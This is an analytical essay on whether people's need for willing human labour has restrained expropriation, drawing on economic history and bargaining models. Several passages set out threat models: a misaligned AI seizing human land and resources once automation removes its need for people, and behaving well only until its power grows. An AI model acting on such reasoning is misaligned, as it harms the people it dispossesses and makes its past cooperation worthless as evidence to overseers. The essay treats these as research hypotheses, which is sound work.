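# Human labour as a restraint on expropriation, and what automation does to it

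## The argument and its terms

Someone strong enough to rob others may still choose to trade with them, because he needs work that they will do well only if he pays them. Economists and AI researchers argue from this that people's usefulness as workers has helped protect their property and lives, and that machines able to do the same work would weaken that protection. The caravans that traded in the interior of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century are a clear case of selfish actors held back by need.

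A typical caravan had 70 or 80 members. It carried cloth, gin, tobacco and some guns inland and came back with ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Caravans were often stronger than the villages because the traders controlled the supply of firearms, most villages were open and undefended, and a raiding party could be back near the coast before anybody tracked it down. Some caravans did plunder. But Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, finds in the reports of about twenty European travellers that traders commonly paid in advance for goods, such as ivory and rubber, that villagers had not yet collected. Villagers kept small stocks, so a raid yielded little, and a trader who wanted more had to pay first and then wait, sometimes for years. Once he had paid, he also had a reason to keep his debtors alive and to keep other caravans away from them.

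Credit gave much less protection to villages whose wealth was in people or cattle, because traders could seize these directly, whereas villagers could leave rubber ungathered. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major part of the trade, and many in the second half, after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858. This evidence is thin because it depends on what travellers happened to write down, but it fits the idea that traders paid for what they needed villagers to gather and were readier to seize what they could march away.

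Adam Smith had made the general observation a century earlier, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he wrote that a person in civilised society needs the help of "great multitudes" at all times, but a whole life is barely long enough to win the friendship of a few. People therefore appeal to one another's interests, and the butcher and the baker provide dinner because they benefit from doing so. Earlier in the book, Smith traced even the poorest person's belongings to the cooperation of "many thousands". He contrasted this dependence with the lives of other animals, most of which, he thought, need no help once they are grown. A spaniel that wants something from a man at his dinner has nothing to trade and can only try to please him.

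Smith was explaining why people specialise, though, and he did not think mutual need alone would keep robbers away. Leeson quotes his view that a property owner can sleep safely only under the magistrate's protection. Smith's chapter supports the narrower point that a selfish person who needs others has a reason to offer them a bargain, while somebody with nothing to offer has to rely on goodwill, as the spaniel does.

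### The four premises

The argument about automation has four premises:

1. Selfish actors have often refrained from taking because they needed other people's willing work.
2. Where that need was absent, the stronger party often treated the weaker party badly. Humanity's treatment of other species is the largest example.
3. Automation can remove the need.
4. The other restraints, such as law, conscience and the cost of force (what it costs to seize something and keep it), may not be strong enough alone.

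The conclusion is that expropriation becomes more likely once machines do the work.

An early version of the argument appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which warns that if companies could sustain and expand an economy without humans, humanity would lose its "trade leverage". *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a formal version, which explicitly assumes, rather than proves, that humans lose leverage as AI grows more capable.

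The premise is only that need often restrains selfish actors, since there are exceptions. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, lists Viking raiders and feudal lords among historical examples of the strong preying on the weak. The lords lived off their serfs' labour and took from them anyway. Needing someone's work can be a motive for forcing him to do it, so the premise concerns work that would suffer under force.

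The conclusion is that losing this restraint makes expropriation more likely, which holds only if nothing else changes to make up for the loss. A reader could accept the historical claims, expect machines to do all the work, and still reject the conclusion because they think the remaining restraints are strong enough. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites on the opposing side, expects law and trade to keep protecting humans, and argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

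### What the terms mean

*Expropriation* is taking someone's land, property, income or freedom without their consent and without fair payment. A caravan expropriated a village's ivory if it carried the ivory off at gunpoint, but not if it haggled hard and then paid. People can dispute what counts as fair, however. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could in principle have paid villagers so little that the trade left them barely better off.

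A *depends* on B when A would lose something valuable if B stopped cooperating, and A could not replace B cheaply. A mine depends on its only engineer but not on any one of its four hundred diggers. The second condition matters a good deal for Smith's multitudes, because a society may be unable to do without workers even though each worker is replaceable. Mohseni shows in a bargaining model that when a buyer can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had if talks had broken down, however badly the buyer needs the input. Workers in this position have leverage only if they can act together or if employers compete for them.

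*Willing work* is work that loses much of its value when it is forced, because it needs care, initiative or trust. For example, a guard can easily see whether a prisoner is breaking stones, but not whether a nurse is paying attention.

A party's *outside option* is what it can get if it refuses the deal on offer. For a docker who turns down a wage, it may be a job at the next port. Mohseni distinguishes the outside option from what the party had before the offer. Suppose a powerful neighbour wants to buy a farm and can divert its stream if the farmer refuses to sell. The farmer's outside option is a farm without water. He may sell peacefully, prefer selling to refusing, and still be worse off than if the neighbour had never arrived.

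*Misaligned* means having aims that conflict with the interests of the people affected. Thompson uses a stricter sense, in which a misaligned AI gives human welfare no weight. His example is a system that aims to make paperclips and needs zinc to do so, which humans own. People and institutions can also be misaligned, for instance a ruler who would rather build palaces than clinics.

*Full automation* is a state in which machines can do every task the economy and the state need, at lower cost than people. A country has not reached it if its factories run without workers but its army still recruits soldiers.

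Mohseni ties several of these ideas together in one condition. Let x be the share of all resources that humans need in order to live as well as they did before AI. Let θ be the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation, and let γ be the cost that humans could impose on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with everything. An AI that cares nothing for humans will then accept an arrangement that leaves them as well off as before only if

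x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose, for illustration, that people need a fifth of all resources, and that the AI would lose a tenth of its output without them and a further twentieth in a conflict. The left-hand side is then 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.15, so the AI would rather refuse any deal that gives people enough. Under full automation the term (1 − θ) falls to zero, leaving only the damage humans can do. That damage also shrinks as a fraction of the AI's output if the output grows faster than people's ability to do damage. However, better technology lets people live as well on fewer resources, which lowers x, and at x = 0.1 the same weak leverage could be enough. How far x can fall is uncertain, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

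### Two kinds of taker

In one version of the argument, the taker is an AI system with aims of its own. This version requires all four premises and three further assumptions: that the system is misaligned, that it can seize and hold things, and that the lessons of human history apply to something that is not human. Thompson offers a reason why those lessons might apply. Acquiring resources efficiently helps a system achieve its final goals, whatever they are, so its choice between buying and stealing should depend on which is more efficient, as a caravan leader's did. If that is right, the need for human labour would restrain such a system for as long as that need lasted.

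An AI taker's need for people covers more than jobs, because it depends on whoever makes its chips, supplies its power and repairs its machines. It stops needing people only when robots can do all of that. The record of how humans treat other species is also more relevant when the taker is an AI, because AI systems differ in kind from people, as humans do from other species. The comparison is imperfect, since Grace (2023) points out that humans fail to trade with ants mostly because the two cannot communicate, whereas AI systems and people could.

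In the other version, the AI obeys, and the people who own or command it expropriate the public. This requires a human elite whose interests conflict with the public's, but it doesn't require misaligned AI. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in revenue or can threaten their hold on power, and that AI able to replace labour removes the revenue motive. Mohseni uses the bargaining model to argue similarly that if AI remains a tool, the public is bargaining with whoever controls it, and the public's fate depends on how much that group cares about everyone else.

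This version also needs all four premises, but evidence about how rulers treated subjects applies to it directly, without an inference from humans to machines, and it could survive even if the comparison with other species failed completely. However, the claim that automation removes the need for people must also cover soldiers, police and officials. An owner of self-running factories who relies on thousands of people to carry out his orders still depends on people. The remaining restraints also differ. Members of an elite may have relatives outside it, share their neighbours' morality, and fear a court. Whether any of this would hold back an AI system depends on how its makers trained it and on who could enforce a judgment against it.

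Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the AI taker, but it might give the human taker a workforce and an army that never refuse orders. Expropriation could also happen more slowly, without anyone intending it. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, whose case 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* summarises, argue that as economies and governments rely less on people, they will serve people less, even if no AI system schemes against anybody.

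### Earning nothing, losing property, and being killed or displaced

Writers on automation often run these three outcomes together, and the four premises do not support them equally.

Earning nothing means that nobody will pay for one's work. Full automation could cause this without any expropriation. A retired couple living on savings and a house they own earn nothing from work, and they may live well. Earning nothing is far more dangerous for people who own little, since their upkeep (the food, land, energy and other goods that keep them alive) then has to come from somebody else's generosity or from the state. *ARCHES* treats the gradual replacement of human workers as a bleak prospect for many people but not yet as a threat to human survival.

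The four premises most directly address expropriation, which requires more than the victim being useless. The taker must also want what the victim has, and expect the gain from seizing it to outweigh the effort of using force, the legal risk and any pangs of conscience. Mohseni accepts that an AI with no need of humans might get everything it wants without touching their property, which would leave humans no worse off than before. The reply is that an AI with insatiable goals can always use more land and energy, including the land and energy that people live on. The same question arises about a human elite, whose wants may or may not be limited.

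People can lose their lives or homes without being robbed. *ARCHES* describes a machine economy whose resource use and waste would endanger humans by default, even though none of the machines was trying to harm them. Mohseni adds that an AI could leave people with less land, energy and materials just by outbidding them. If a landlord sells a building to a data-centre company, the tenant has to move, even though nobody has violated anyone's property rights. Secure title would protect a landowner from confiscation, but it would not help that tenant, who owns no land and, under full automation, would have no wage to rent somewhere else.

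## When trading pays better than taking

A small model can show how the need for someone's work decides between trade and robbery. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A stronger party can trade with a weaker one, take from it, or leave it alone, and five quantities matter:

- G is the value to the stronger party of the weaker party's willing work, over its next best alternative, such as other workers or a machine.
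- w is the pay for that work.
- R is the value of what the stronger party could seize, such as land, cattle or stores.
- s is the share of G that the stronger party could still get by forcing the weaker party to work.
- F is the cost of force.

The stronger party gets G − w from trading, R + sG − F from taking, and 0 from leaving the other party alone. All amounts are present values, so future gains and costs count for less the further off they are.

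Suppose pay is 40% of G, the weaker party owns things worth 30, and forced work is worth 30% as much as willing work. The table shows the stronger party's gains for different values of G and F.

| Situation | G | F | Trading | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work is valuable | 100 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| A machine does most of it | 10 | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| The same, but force costs more | 10 | 40 | 6 | −7 |
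| The same, but force costs less | 10 | 5 | 6 | 28 |

At first the stronger party pays for the work, though it could rob the weaker party at a profit of 40. Once the machine arrives, robbery is the better choice, even though the stronger party is no greedier and the weaker party is no easier to rob. Robbery becomes the better choice when G falls below about 33, the point where 0.6G equals 10 + 0.3G.

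In the last two rows, the need for work stays at its new low level and only the cost of force changes. Doubling that cost restores trade, and cutting it to 5 more than doubles the gain from taking. Dependence and the cost of force are therefore separate restraints, and either can be enough when the other is weak. Under full automation G is zero, so the stronger party only compares R with F. It gains 10 by taking if F is 20, but leaves people alone if F is more than 30.

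In the model, if overseers could extract 70% of the work's value by force, taking would yield 80 at a G of 100, against 60 from trading, and the gap would widen as the work became more valuable. Being needed therefore protects people only if forced work is worth less to the stronger party than willing work is after wages. The caravan traders of west central Africa, who paid for rubber but were more willing to seize cattle and people, fit this pattern.

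The model applies whether the stronger party is an AI system or a group of people who command AI. If the takers are people, F includes paying their soldiers and keeping them loyal. Machines that replaced those soldiers could lower F while other machines lowered G.

### Peace without dependence

So far the weaker party has had no chance to respond, but it could try to buy the stronger party off. In the table's second row, the stronger party gains 13 by taking, while the weaker party loses all 30 of its belongings. If the weaker party instead handed over 10 and went on working for the same pay, the stronger party would get 16 and the weaker party would keep 20. Both would prefer this to a robbery. The payment is still expropriation, because the weaker party consents only to avoid something worse.

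The economist John Umbeck proposed a general rule that an agreement must give each side at least as much as it could expect to win by force. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* (Benson, 2006) applies this rule to Native American tribes, adapting Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's raid-or-trade model of relations between Native Americans and white settlers. Benson notes that even if one side would rather fight, the other may be able to pay it enough tribute to keep the peace. He also gives a historical example of force becoming easier to use. Horses reached the Plains tribes at different times, and the tribes that got them first could fight more easily than their neighbours.

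The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known version of this argument. War destroys things, so some settlement should usually leave both sides better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

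By the same arithmetic, a weak party can expect much less from a deal. Suppose the prize is 100, the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 5. The stronger side expects 95 − 5 = 90 from a war and the weaker side expects 5 − 5 = 0, so both prefer any deal that leaves the weaker side between 0 and 10. In Fearon's general notation, where the prize is 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of war, both sides prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

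This calculation doesn't assume that either side needs the other's work, so peace is possible without dependence. But the weaker side's share is small. It can get at most 10, of which 5 reflects its slim chance of winning and 5 the cost it can impose on the stronger side. If machines did the fighting and cut the stronger side's cost from 5 to 1, the weaker side's maximum would fall to 6. If the stronger side can make a final offer and walk away, the weaker side may get nothing.

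The result rests on three assumptions: the sides know that there is one true probability of victory, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide what they are fighting over. The first often fits real disputes poorly, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon argues that before the war of 1904 the Japanese could not convince the Russians of the quality of Japanese forces, because the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements and explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

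*War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model can therefore show which changes make a fight or a bad bargain more likely, but it is a poor guide to any single case.

### Why a shift in power makes promises hard to keep

Even when both sides agree about who is stronger, they may fail to settle if they expect the balance of power to change. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because one side would gain by breaking the agreement later and nobody can enforce it.

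Suppose two sides contest land that yields 10 a year, and both value each year's yield at nine tenths of the previous year's, so that the whole stream is worth 100 today. This year the sides are equally strong. From next year one of them will have a 95% chance of winning any war, and a war costs each side 5.

The declining side expects 50 − 5 = 45 if it fights now. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can offer it at most the whole of this year's yield, which is 10. From next year, however, the rising side could get 90 out of 100 by fighting, so it will leave the other side no more than 10, which is worth 9 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 19 to the declining side, so it fights. Both sides would do better by sharing the land equally for ever, which would give each of them 50, but the rising side cannot commit to that.

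Fearon stresses that this can happen even when the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In one of his examples, the concession would itself have shifted power. The Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939, and the Finns refused partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. A destructive war followed.

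A falling need for labour creates the same difficulty. While G is 100, the stronger party can promise never to seize anything and lose nothing by keeping the promise, because it gains more from trading. When G has fallen to 10, keeping the promise means giving up 7, since taking would yield 13 and trading yields 6. A selfish party that foresees the machine has good reason to trade peacefully until the machine arrives and to take afterwards. Whether the party is an AI system or a company's owners, its earlier good conduct is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later.

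Workers who expect automation to weaken their bargaining position have a reason to strike or resist while withholding their labour still does damage, even if a lasting bargain would be better for everyone. The problem eases if the side gaining power can give some of it up. Fearon points to the European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let rivals make gains too, and sometimes did.

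### Repeated dealings and reputation

People who expect to meet again often treat each other better, and the model partly allows for this because G is a present value. Suppose the work is worth 10 a year indefinitely, starting a year from now. A ruler who discounts the future at 10% a year values the work at 100 and trades. A ruler who discounts at 50%, perhaps because he expects a coup, values it at 20. He would get 12 from trading and 16 from taking, so he robs people whom the patient ruler would pay. Mancur Olson's contrast between roving and settled bandits rests on a similar difference in how much they value future income.

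But patience doesn't always lead to peace. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. The threat of later punishment can't protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Some writers on AI describe humans and AI systems as facing a related prisoner's dilemma.

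Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) show in *Economics of Conflict* how caring about the future can cause a war. In their model, two roughly equal sides contest a resource over two periods. A war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer needs to arm. If weapons are decisive enough and the second period counts as much as the first, both sides prefer war whenever it would destroy less than a fifth of the resource. If the second period counts half as much, the threshold falls to a seventh. A party that has to guard its victims for ever faces a similar temptation to get rid of them, unless it needs their work.

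Reputation with third parties is a further restraint. Suppose other suppliers would stop dealing with a known robber, and losing their trade would cost the stronger party 30 on top of the ordinary cost of force. With G at 100, taking would yield only 10, against 60 from trading. With G at 10, taking would yield −17, so reputation alone would be enough to deter it. But the machine that replaces one supplier may replace the others too. If it cut the value of their trade to a tenth, losing that trade would cost only 3. With G still at 10, taking would then yield 10, against 6 from trading, so reputation would no longer be enough. Third parties who could retaliate by force would still be a restraint, since their threat doesn't depend on trade.

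The weaker side can also build a reputation. Fearon suggests that small groups such as the Chechens sometimes fight wars they expect to lose so that others will think them hard to subjugate. This may raise F for the next aggressor, but it does the group serious harm and works only if the group survives.

### Production and appropriation

Economists usually assume that property is secure and ask what people will then produce and exchange, but some of the discipline's founders took a wider view. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into "war" and "contract", according to whether the people affected consented, and Vilfredo Pareto distinguished producing goods from appropriating goods that others had produced. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, complains that later economists studied production and exchange almost exclusively, although predation is also a way of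 making a living. He argues that even peaceful exchange is influenced by what would happen if the parties fought.

The models that he and others developed start with people who must divide their effort between producing goods and arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a basic version in which each side's chance of winning the whole output equals its share of all the weapons. If two equal sides have 100 days of labour each, and a day of farming produces one unit of food, each side spends 50 days on weapons. Together they produce 100 units of food, half of what they could have had. Neither would gain by disarming alone, because the other would then take everything. They waste the same effort if they never fight and divide the food according to their strength.

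In this setting being productive is a handicap. If one side produces four times as much food in a day as the other, it gives up four times as much food for each day it spends on weapons. The less productive side therefore arms twice as heavily and gets two thirds of the output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, the best-fed people were kings, lords and knights, or others with power over specialists in violence. High productivity makes someone a better trading partner, but where nobody enforces property rights it also makes him a more attractive target and gives him less reason to arm.

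The same model has a more encouraging result for the poor, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. A poorer side gives up less by fighting for a share of a richer side's output, so it puts a larger part of its resources into arms and may end up equally strong. In the basic version, however, the two sides become equally strong only if the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources. That version also assumes that both sides are equally good at making weapons. Neither condition seems safe to assume when one side, whether an AI system or a human elite, controls most of the machines.

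Insecure property need not lead to open conflict. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that two sides can cooperate even in a single encounter, though one may still dominate the other. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and examine whether there can be an equilibrium in which nobody makes offensive weapons and all property is secure. In the earlier illustration, good fortifications would raise F and could protect people whose work nobody wanted.

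A shortage of workers also reduces what conquest is worth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a country which wins territory and drives out the inhabitants may have more land than its own people can use. Suppose two sides with 100 workers each contest 100 fields, and each side's harvest is the square root of the product of its fields and workers. If they split the fields equally, each harvests about 71. If they fight with even odds, the winner harvests 100 and the loser nothing, so each side's expected harvest is 50. Both should therefore prefer to split the land, even if fighting destroys nothing.

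If machines can farm any field without workers, 50 fields yield 50 and 100 fields yield 100. The equal split is then worth exactly as much as the gamble, so this reason for settling disappears. Automation can therefore encourage taking both by making other people's work less valuable and by making their land more useful to whoever seizes it.

These results are all theoretical and depend on assumptions about how weapons turn into victories. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of that relationship, so the direction of the effects is more believable than the exact fractions.

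### What the model leaves out

The trade-or-take model treats the stronger party as a single decision-maker that bears all the costs of its decisions. Fearon makes the same simplification, but acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. In the illustration with G at 100, a ruler who could pass the whole cost of force on to others would get 60 from taking, as much as from trading. This ability to shift costs matters more when the takers are people. An AI system might bear its own losses, though it might also use equipment and people that it would not mind losing.

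Moral motives are the largest omission. A person who thinks robbery is wrong may refuse without calculating anything. One could represent his conscience as a deduction from what he gains by robbery, and in the table's second row any deduction greater than 7 would stop him. But conscience may be less reliable when a lot is at stake. Hirshleifer accepts that unselfishness exists but advises against relying on it, and he doubts that much follows from experiments in which people cooperate over small sums.

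Benson suggests that people tend to adopt beliefs that justify what already benefits them. He argues that the gains from raiding produced the warrior ethic of the Plains tribes, rather than the ethic causing the raiding. If he is right, a society that stopped needing its workers might gradually find reasons to think less of them. But beliefs can also restrain people. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that, even with no authority over them, two sides arm less when they follow a norm of dividing the gains from peace equally than when they divide everything according to strength.

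The model also has no courts or police. These raise F, since a thief risks prison, and they can also solve the commitment problem by enforcing promises. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that modern states restrain appropriation through law, checks and balances, and bureaucracies that do not depend on one person, whereas earlier states relied heavily on the ruler and had difficulty making lasting commitments.

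They add that this protection is expensive even in rich countries, where much of the conflict happens through lawsuits and lobbying. A wealthy group can spend money to influence the rules without using violence. The law protects the weaker party only as long as the stronger one cannot take control of the courts and the police.

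## Forced labour and taken land

Powerful people have often coerced the workers they needed. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) notes that slavery and forced labour were the usual ways of getting work done in most ancient civilisations, and that feudal dues and services remained the main form of employment in Europe outside the cities until the nineteenth century. If being needed protects workers, it is hard to explain why free wage labour has been so unusual.

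The settlement of the United States poses the opposite problem. Settlers wanted Native American land and had little need for Native American labour, yet for about half a century the government acquired the land more often by treaty than by battle. Something other than a need for labour must have restrained the government. In both histories the people taking land or labour were human, as a human elite commanding AI would be.

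### Why landlords bound the workers they needed

The economist Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969; journal version 1970) that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land that anyone may farm. An employer must offer the family about 100 sacks, so he gains nothing by hiring them, and the country fills up with family farms. If the government reserves all the land for a class of landowners but lets peasants move, the landowners compete for scarce workers and bid their pay back up towards 100 sacks. The landowners can live without working only if the government also ties peasants to their estates. A landowner can then leave each family 50 sacks and keep the rest.

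Domar took the idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow spent about half the sixteenth century at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden. Taxes could not pay for its armies, so it gave soldiers land and expected peasants to support them. The conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil to the east. Many peasants left for it, and landlords in the centre competed for those who stayed. The great magnates could offer peasants more privileges and protection than ordinary soldiers could, so they favoured free movement, while the soldiers lobbied against it. The soldiers got their way once the magnates had lost much of their power. Domar observes that even in the nineteenth century, Russian novelists conveyed a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom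 mentioned his acres.

These peasants lost their freedom because landlords needed them. A landlord cares about what is left after he pays for the work, so it mattered little whether serfs worked as well as free people. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 80, while a serf produces 70 and costs 30 in upkeep. The landlord keeps 20 from the free worker and 40 from the serf, so he will not free anybody, although the country would produce more if he did. In the trade-or-take model, this is the case where force extracts enough to make taking more profitable than paying.

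Now suppose the population grows until competition for jobs pushes the free wage down to 35. A free worker then leaves the landlord 65, so the landlord no longer gains by owning people, as he did when labour was scarce and free wages were high. Domar writes that serfs in this position become free, "provided they stay poor".

Domar thought free land was not enough to produce serfdom. The northern United States had plenty of it but remained a country of family farms, because nobody created a landed class and bound workers to it. He treated a government's decision to do this as external to his model, and said he would need help from historians and political scientists to explain it.

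### After the Black Death

The plague that struck western Europe in the late 1340s killed much of the population and left far more land per worker. Serfdom had been declining in England, and by Domar's reasoning the lords should now have restored it, but they failed to. Domar wondered whether they had turned to sheep, which need a lot of land and few shepherds, but English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. That left him with a political explanation. The plague had probably emptied some estates more than others, and the lords who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract new ones, so they had no reason to support a ban on movement. Richard II's government did legislate, but Domar thought its measures half-hearted, and they did not work.

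Other historians think scarcity itself freed the peasants. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarises the view of Michael Postan, and of Douglass North and Robert Thomas, that peasants gained because they could leave for vacant farms or town workshops. Robert Brenner objected that populations fell in eastern Europe too, yet lords there imposed more forced labour, a change known as the second serfdom. Scarcity therefore cannot fully explain either outcome, since it preceded freedom in one region and serfdom in another.

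Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model in which both can happen. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which stands for guards, threats, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. He also sets a wage for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who refuses the offer suffers harm g before escaping to his outside option, u. He will therefore accept any offer worth at least u − g to him, and the employer offers exactly that. The threat of harm lowers the wage even if the employer never carries it out.

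A threat saves the employer money only in years when the work succeeds, because those are the only years when he would otherwise pay the wage. Suppose a threat costs 6 a year to maintain and takes 10 off the wage for a good harvest. It saves an average of 8 a year against a worker who succeeds in eight years out of ten, but only 4 against one who succeeds in four, so the employer will use it only against the first. Effort and coercion therefore rise together in the model, and a coerced worker is better off with a less productive master, which is nearly the reverse of the idea that being useful keeps people safe.

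Scarcity affects coercion in two ways. It raises the price of what workers produce, so their effort is worth more and so is the force that extracts it. It also raises the wage a runaway could earn elsewhere, which makes force less worthwhile. The outcome depends on the gap between the value of a successful worker's output and his outside option, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Situation | Value of output | Outside option | Gap |
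|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After it, with towns and empty farms nearby | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| After it, with grain exports and few towns | 140 | 50 | 90 |

Workers are equally scarce in the last two rows, but coercion falls where they have somewhere to go and rises where they do not. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this difference explains why western and eastern Europe diverged, since western buyers wanted eastern grain and eastern towns were few and weak. They call this account plausible but do not measure either effect for the period. They do cite evidence that higher demand for labour can increase coercion, from research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman on nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could prosecute workers who broke their contracts.

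A runaway's prospects also depend on how other employers behave, because he may fall into the hands of another one who uses force. Let γ be the chance of this, G the general level of coercion, and ũ the wage in free employment. Then

u = ũ − (γ / (1 − γ)) × G.

Each unit of coercion in the economy reduces what a runaway can expect by one unit if γ is one half, and by three units if γ is three quarters. A town that shelters runaways lowers γ, which helps even peasants who never leave, because their lord knows that they could. In this model, a better outside option gives a worker something better to escape to and also leads his employer to spend less on guns.

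The model is weaker on politics. In the version described here, each employer coerces workers independently, whereas landowners have usually worked together through courts and legislatures, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge. A government can also remove workers' outside options by decree, as Russia's did when it forbade peasants to move to good land on the Volga.

### Work that force spoils

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Fenoaltea (1984) argued that some slaves fared better than others because of the kind of work they did. Pain and fear can make a person dig faster, but they are much less effective when the work needs care. A frightened or angry person concentrates badly and may do expensive damage on purpose, so the master has to pay for constant supervision. Masters therefore tended to use pain and fear on slaves who hauled and dug, and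 to reward slaves whose work needed care, sometimes with money or freedom.

In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock with picks were free. In the Colombian Chocó, masters freed slave miners at high rates. Mining is usually brute labour, but these miners were recovering gold from loose deposits, where care mattered more than effort.

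Farming varied in the same way. Vines and olive trees take years to establish, and a careless or vengeful worker can ruin them. Fenoaltea calculates that the investment per slave in a Roman vineyard was worth about as much as the slave. In the American South, the property a slave could easily damage was worth only about a quarter as much as an average slave. Columella, a Roman writer on agriculture, advised against using chain gangs and wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty.

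American owners freed about 0.06% of slaves a year in the 1850s. A modern estimate for Italy between 81 and 49 BC is 16,000 freed a year out of three or four million, roughly seven to nine times the American rate. The difference fits Fenoaltea's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the Roman figure is a guess based on revenue from a tax, and many southern states had made it legally difficult to free a slave.

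Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the pattern differently. In their model, more productive workers attract more coercion, so a coerced worker has good reason not to get better at his job. He is better off learning skills he could use elsewhere, and he may even gain by sabotaging his master's equipment. An employer who wants workers to master a particular craft may therefore get more from them by using less force. This explanation depends on what workers expect to happen to them later, whereas Fenoaltea's depends on how pain affects the work. Under either explanation, an employer who needs care or skill has a selfish reason to bargain.

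A master does not necessarily have a reason to free his slaves. Household slaves did work that required trust, and their masters rewarded loyalty, but when ancient masters freed a servant, they often required him to go on serving. John McDonogh, who ran a building business in Louisiana, let skilled slaves buy their freedom. He refused $5,000 for one man who could buy his own freedom for $600. Fenoaltea thinks this was philanthropy, since a master interested only in profit would have sold the man, or kept him and treated him well.

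People are protected when their willing work is needed and they have a real chance to leave or refuse. The pick-men of Potosí met both conditions, but the carriers met neither, although the mines could not have run without carriers. People also need farm animals, but that need does not protect the animals, because they cannot refuse. The first premise is therefore true only in this narrower form, which does not cover many of the people whose labour rulers have wanted.

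An AI system that depended on people to build its chips might bargain with the engineers and coerce the people who dug the ore. A human elite might do the same. Fenoaltea's explanation also depends on supervision being expensive. If machines could detect carelessness as easily as a guard detects idleness, forced work would lose less of its value, and skilled workers could lose some of their protection well before machines could replace them.

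### Buying land and taking it

By the sixteenth century English peasants were free, and landowners were converting cropland to sheep pasture. Thomas More complained that the sheep were devouring men. As Domar points out, this change creates a surplus of workers, which removes the motive for serfdom, but it did not protect tenants whose landlords wanted the land they lived on.

North America is a much larger case of people wanting land without its inhabitants. Native peoples were already farming there. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) cites a French traveller who in 1669 reported six square miles of maize around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village. It also cites a canal system in what is now Arizona that could irrigate an estimated ten thousand acres. The early United States recognised Native nations as sovereign and negotiated with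 them by treaty, but by the end of the nineteenth century it held most of their land.

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why relations between Native Americans and white settlers, which began fairly peacefully, became so violent. In their model, each side decides whether to press its claim to a piece of land or give it up. If both press their claims, they can negotiate or fight. As in Fearon's account of war, both should prefer to negotiate, so the increase in fighting needs an explanation.

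Their evidence is a count of treaties and battles by decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which quotes a newspaper summary of the argument, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. After the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, an introduction to the article, describes the same pattern but dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830.

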